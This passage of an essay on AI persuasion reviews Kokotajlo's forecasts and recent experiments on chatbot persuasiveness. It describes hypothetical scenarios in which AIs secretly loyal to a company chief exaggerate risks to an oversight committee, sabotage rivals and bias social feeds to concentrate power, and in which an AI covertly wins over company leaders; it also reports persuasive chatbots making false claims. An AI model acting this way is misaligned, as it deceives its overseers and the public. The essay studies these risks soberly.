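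The essay does not support the most extreme outcome, a decisive strategic advantage. An ideology held by 92% of a country's people may still face foreign rivals with armies and persuasion tools of their own. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* considers a more limited outcome, in which an AI with unusual values promotes them openly through writing, videos and social media. It suggests that partly shifting the world's values may be a better option for such an AI than a small chance of total control. Unlike that AI, a persuasion tool in Kokotajlo's sense does not need aims of its own.

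### Persuasion on behalf of one man

In later scenarios, far more capable persuaders lead to much greater concentrations of power. Alex Kastner wrote one such scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Kastner assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. In the story, the company's AIs are secretly loyal to him.

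Their first targets are a handful of officials. In 2027 the government sets up a committee to oversee the company, and some members consider seizing more authority. The AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Its successor, Agent-5, helps persuade the government to give the company the computing power of rival American projects. Agent-5 turns to the public only in late 2028. It writes speeches and posts for everyone ambitious, but it writes better ones for the company's chief executive and quietly sabotages his rivals. It also runs most social media feeds, or writes their code, and promotes flattering stories about him. He becomes the real power behind the president.

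Agent-5 combines the coach and the feeder from Kokotajlo's essay. Access to it is extremely uneven, and the public depends on the same AI for much of the information it would need to defend itself. But Agent-5 is not one of the narrow tools that could arrive before AGI. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the chief executive is in "an essentially winning position" as soon as the AIs are loyal to him, more than a year before they start working on public opinion. Persuasion then lets him turn that position into power without a coup. The team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takes over for itself. Those guesses are not estimates of this particular route, which Kastner described as one of a few that seemed about equally likely.

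A commenter doubted that biased feeds and slight sabotage could do so much. The commenter guessed that they would multiply the odds of success by ten at most, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, for an AI only somewhat superhuman at politics. Kokotajlo answered that Agent-5 is a collective of millions of copies, so it might succeed even if each were only as good as a top human politician. Kastner added that it could tailor its nudges to each person's emotional triggers. The commenter came to think that success was more likely than not if the AI was wildly superhuman at politics, as the scenario supposes. Someone else objected that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, but no known way to get a particular person to do a particular thing.

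### Persuading the few

*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* depends on that ability. It grew out of an argument with a friend, who held that there is something like an efficient market for power. The friend thought that society notices new tricks and resists them, unlike a computer, which can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The post's reply is that if Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon could each take over a country, a superhuman AI could help a human proxy do the same. The AI could also back many proxies at once and concentrate on those who made progress.

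The historical examples show that people can seize a state, but not that anyone could have picked the winners in advance. Backing many candidates would improve the odds. If 100 proxies each had an independent 1% chance of seizing power, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. The real chance would be lower, because proxies would get in each other's way and the exposure of one would put the authorities on guard against the others.

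The post also suggests, more worryingly, that an AI might need to persuade only the leaders of an AI company. These leaders tend to expect good things from AI, especially AI they helped make. Their products write software that runs almost everywhere, and nearly a billion people talk to them, so an AI that had won the leaders over could spy on a vast scale and reach the public later. Strong public debate would offer little protection, because the decisive conversations would be private. One commenter imagined an even more modest scenario, in which a likeable AI brings together five talented people who would never otherwise have trusted one another.

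This may no longer be persuasion. In another LessWrong exchange, one writer worried that an AI adviser could get a leader to dismiss or distrust particular human advisers. A critic replied that a leader with such a capable AI would be tempted to defer to it on every question of strategy because it was usually right. The danger would then come from the AI's competence, and a filter for manipulative messages would not detect it.

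Another commenter on the post described two ways AI could change how power is distributed. If it made everyone about equally persuasive, many more people would compete for influence and power would be spread more evenly. Alternatively, an unelected oligarchy with access to the most expensive machinery ever built might use that machinery's output to gain and keep power over everyone else. Which is more likely depends on premise 3, particularly on whether the public can use persuaders as good as those the owners keep for themselves.

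## What forecasts and experiments have shown since

Kokotajlo's essay gave no dates, which made it hard to test. He supplied some in August 2021 with *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI in which persuasion tools play a large part. He wrote it one year at a time, starting with 2022 and treating each year as fact when he wrote the next. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, but he knew of no equally detailed story that seemed more plausible.

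### Four internets by 2026

By 2024 in the story, governments and companies are training large models to persuade. Russia uses them to produce much more online propaganda cheaply. Publishers who used to test rival headlines now test rival opening paragraphs, which a model drafts from their data. Some of these systems learn from clicks and sales, while others learn from polls and are rewarded for moving readers towards a chosen opinion. News feeds steer users away from writing anything a censor would want to remove in the next 48 hours. Chatbots earn part of their reward by bringing people round to "better views".

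In the forecast, the tools have improved surprisingly fast by 2026, and regulation is patchy. The models behind them are expensive to build, so small firms use Google's and accept the censorship and propaganda that come with them. A Christian coalition builds its own email, social network and payment system, but they are full of bugs and the coalition's propaganda is years behind. The internet is divided into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions without feeling any pressure. Many Western governments are in gridlock because their politicians live in the same online environment.

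This puts dates on premises 3 and 4, that unequal tools produce a few strong ideologies and that society becomes less able to act. A commenter thought the internet would take longer to split. Kokotajlo conceded that predicting a complete set of right-wing services by around 2024 was probably too bold, and that most of the Western right would still be using Facebook.

He described a plainer danger in the "mundane" scenario of his reply to *Risks from AI persuasion*. AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold, so that one censor with good software can do the work of hundreds. AI tools also double the effect of propaganda by journalists, speechwriters and the designers of recommendation algorithms. As an example, he supposed that each weekly hour of slanted media moved a person two percentile points along the ideological spectrum in 2020, and would move them four with the new tools. If the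 effect is proportional to the hours watched, someone who watches five hours a week would move 20 points instead of 10. All of this happens by 2026, with little technology that didn't exist in 2021. Kokotajlo wanted researchers to track the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda over time, which would have made the scenario easy to check.

In December 2021 the LessWrong user niplav reviewed the original essay and drew four predictions from it. They appear in niplav's *Text Reviews*, a collection begun in 2020:

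- More than 100 million people in the US and Europe would talk to chatbots regularly.
- A government would turn out to have spent over $1 billion on automating propaganda.
- Online ideological conflicts would spill into the real world more often.
- The internet would break up into walled gardens.

Kokotajlo objected that he had a longer timeline in mind, "more like five years". He doubted that any single government would ever spend the billion dollars. He also doubted that chatbots would become important, because the best persuasion tools "now, and possibly always, are non-chatbots".

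Those five years are now almost over. Chatbots have spread even faster than his story predicted, but the four territories have not appeared.

### How Kokotajlo came to think he had missed

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Kokotajlo added a note to his story. He wrote that he was "a bit less concerned" about AI propaganda than before, though he wasn't sure why and suspected he might just be in a more optimistic mood. He linked to a critique but didn't say which of its points had persuaded him.

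Kokotajlo had already heard a good reason for doubt in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, about two years after GPT-3 came out. His critic argued that most media companies try to hold people's attention rather than change their opinions, and that AI would not alter this. Attention is much easier to measure, and it brings in revenue. A site that trains its systems to change minds needs a subsidy to compete with one that trains them to keep people reading. The critic also expected persuaders to gain a lot from first learning that their audience is unlike themselves, but less from each further round of audience research.

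Kokotajlo called these good points but replied that censorship also costs money, and platforms were doing more of it anyway. As far as he knew, no platform was using its users' opinions directly as a training signal, but he thought it plausible that one might. In a later comment he wrote that he had been "mostly wrong" about the speed of censorship. Officials were only then discussing how to use ChatGPT, so he inferred that they had probably not used weaker language models earlier.

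Scott Alexander put it more bluntly in *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He joked that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then listed the exceptions, including that a rise in AI-generated propaganda "failed to materialize". Alexander was helping Kokotajlo with his next forecast at the time, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the mistake.

In another Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander suggested one reason bots might achieve little. Famous people already deal with many strangers who want to argue with them, often by accepting replies only from people they follow. Ordinary users gather in small communities with their own jargon and standards, which an off-the-shelf chatbot probably can't imitate. This is evidence against premise 2, because people had these defences before the bots arrived. But the defences only work against strangers, not against a chatbot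 that a person has chosen to consult.

Kokotajlo gave his fullest account in 2026, when Clara Collier interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had appeared, but less than he had feared. He used to say this was because governments, companies and political parties had been slow to use the technology for evil purposes, but he told Collier he was no longer sure.

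Another explanation Kokotajlo offered was that he had extrapolated a political trend that then reversed. In 2021, it seemed to him that many technology companies were openly left-wing and were influencing debate through moderation. He expected them to automate this moderation and their opponents to build their own services. Instead, such moderation became less popular, some companies switched to supporting Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Conservatives therefore had less need for a separate internet. Even Twitter did not become a complete echo chamber, since plenty of leftists stayed.

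There was also a technical obstacle. Barnes had noted that real changes of opinion are hard to measure, and Collier pointed out that it is especially hard to measure them quickly enough to guide training. Someone at OpenAI had told Kokotajlo that its product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. If that is right, the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted the companies' behaviour better than Kokotajlo did.

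Collier also thought that giving a chatbot a political slant might be harder than people expected. Models from different companies, even Chinese ones, tend to give similar answers on controversial questions, and a Chinese developer had told her that this comes from the training data. Kokotajlo found that plausible but thought she was looking at the wrong evidence. A company serious about persuasion would give its chatbot only a very slight tilt, so no single answer need look suspicious, and the evidence would be in what happened to users over many conversations. He didn't believe companies were doing this, because no whistleblower had come forward and the companies seemed keen to stay on good terms with every political faction.

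Kokotajlo still has "huge error bars" on how much bots affect public debate. The effect might be negligible, or as large as he predicted but unnoticed. The people who run bot farms may know, but they don't publish their findings, and Collier added that the platforms probably have useful data that they don't share. Kokotajlo admitted that he reads Reddit and Twitter to find out what ordinary people think, even though bots could easily mislead him.

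His uncertainty is reasonable for covert influence but not for the whole forecast, since everyone would know if most people had confined themselves to one of four separate internets. The failure of that prediction counts against a rapid move to fewer, stronger ideologies. It counts much less against premise 1, because the tools may be strong even if the companies best placed to use them had no commercial reason to do so. Experiments are a better test of how strong the tools are.

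### Seventy-seven thousand conversations

The largest experiments come from Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* in 2025. They recruited 76,977 people in Britain and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people a model had tried to persuade with a control group. A typical version of the chatbot moved opinion by about 9 percentage points, and the version that combined the most effective methods moved it by about 16. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

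The team also varied how it built and instructed the chatbots. The first two gains below are relative to the chatbot's starting effect, so a 50% gain raises an 8-point effect to 12 points. The other two are in points on the scale.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Extra training for persuasion | up to 51% |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 27% |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | about 1.6 points |
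| Personal information about the participant | less than 1 point |

One kind of training resembled what Kokotajlo had imagined in 2020. The researchers used past conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would persuade best. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. With this method, a small Llama model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. That supports premise 1, since none of these systems was an AGI. It weakens premise 3, because a method that works on a small, free model is hard for one government or company to keep to itself.

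The results fit less well with Kokotajlo's idea of a tool that finds the right psychological trick for each demographic. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* attributes the models' success mostly to arguments dense with information, and notes that strong arguments ought to persuade people. But some of the most persuasive models were also among the least accurate. The version that moved people by 16 points got nearly a third of its factual claims wrong. Someone who hears twenty claims in a short conversation can't check them all, so a chatbot can persuade people by seeming well informed even when it is wrong. This is a problem for the hope that better arguments will help the truth win.

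Personalisation might matter more in the months of daily conversation that chiefly worried Barnes, which these experiments did not test.

### Against paid humans, and before elections

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, also from 2025. Participants took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers. As they answered, either a human or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed Claude's suggestions about 7.6 percentage points more often than the humans'. Claude raised their accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones.

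The second result bears on premise 2. Kokotajlo's examples of fields where the truth tends to win are mostly ones where people suffer for their mistakes. These participants lost money by being wrong, yet Claude still misled many of them. But few people have strong feelings about quiz questions, and the human persuaders were not professionals. The study shows that an AI from 2024 could be more persuasive than motivated amateurs in short arguments over facts.

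Election choices are closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the candidates in conversations with more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are large compared with the average of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in American general elections. But Lin and colleagues measured what people said about the candidates, while many of the campaign experiments measured effects closer to polling day, when voters are harder to persuade.

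A campaign also has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. A 2025 study by Zhongren Chen, Kalla and others, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, took this into account. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, the chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. The team estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary methods. A campaign would thus get 1.4 to 2.1 times as much persuasion for its money, and the top of that range is close to the doubling in Kokotajlo's mundane scenario. But the team also found that ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale, so a campaign could not move its whole budget to chatbots.

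Morgan Wack and colleagues found similar evidence in a real influence operation, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using AI to write its articles. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that the site then published more, and on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. AI had made propaganda easier to produce without making each article more effective. The study doesn't show how many people the site persuaded outside the survey.

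### From a changed answer to lasting power

Premise 4 requires much more than a change in what people say after a conversation. Suppose a party gets a tenth of voters to talk to a chatbot that moves them 9 points, and 40% of the effect lasts a month. After that month, average opinion across the electorate has moved by 0.1 × 9 × 0.4, or 0.36 points. If a rival party reaches as many voters with an equally good chatbot, the two effects roughly cancel. Some people whose opinions change won't vote differently, and a party that wins an election this way can lose the next one.

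A third of a point could still decide a very close election, and a party could repeat the conversations before the effect wore off. The models in these experiments are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that making models larger would alone make them only modestly more persuasive, but that training them to persuade could add considerably more.

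Unlike a party, the company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't have to persuade anyone to start talking. If it gave its chatbot a slight political tilt, it could reach hundreds of millions of people, in conversations that could continue for years. To measure how large the effect would be, researchers would have to follow the opinions of people who use differently tilted chatbots over many months, because short experiments with paid strangers can't capture it. The companies hold most of the data the researchers would need.
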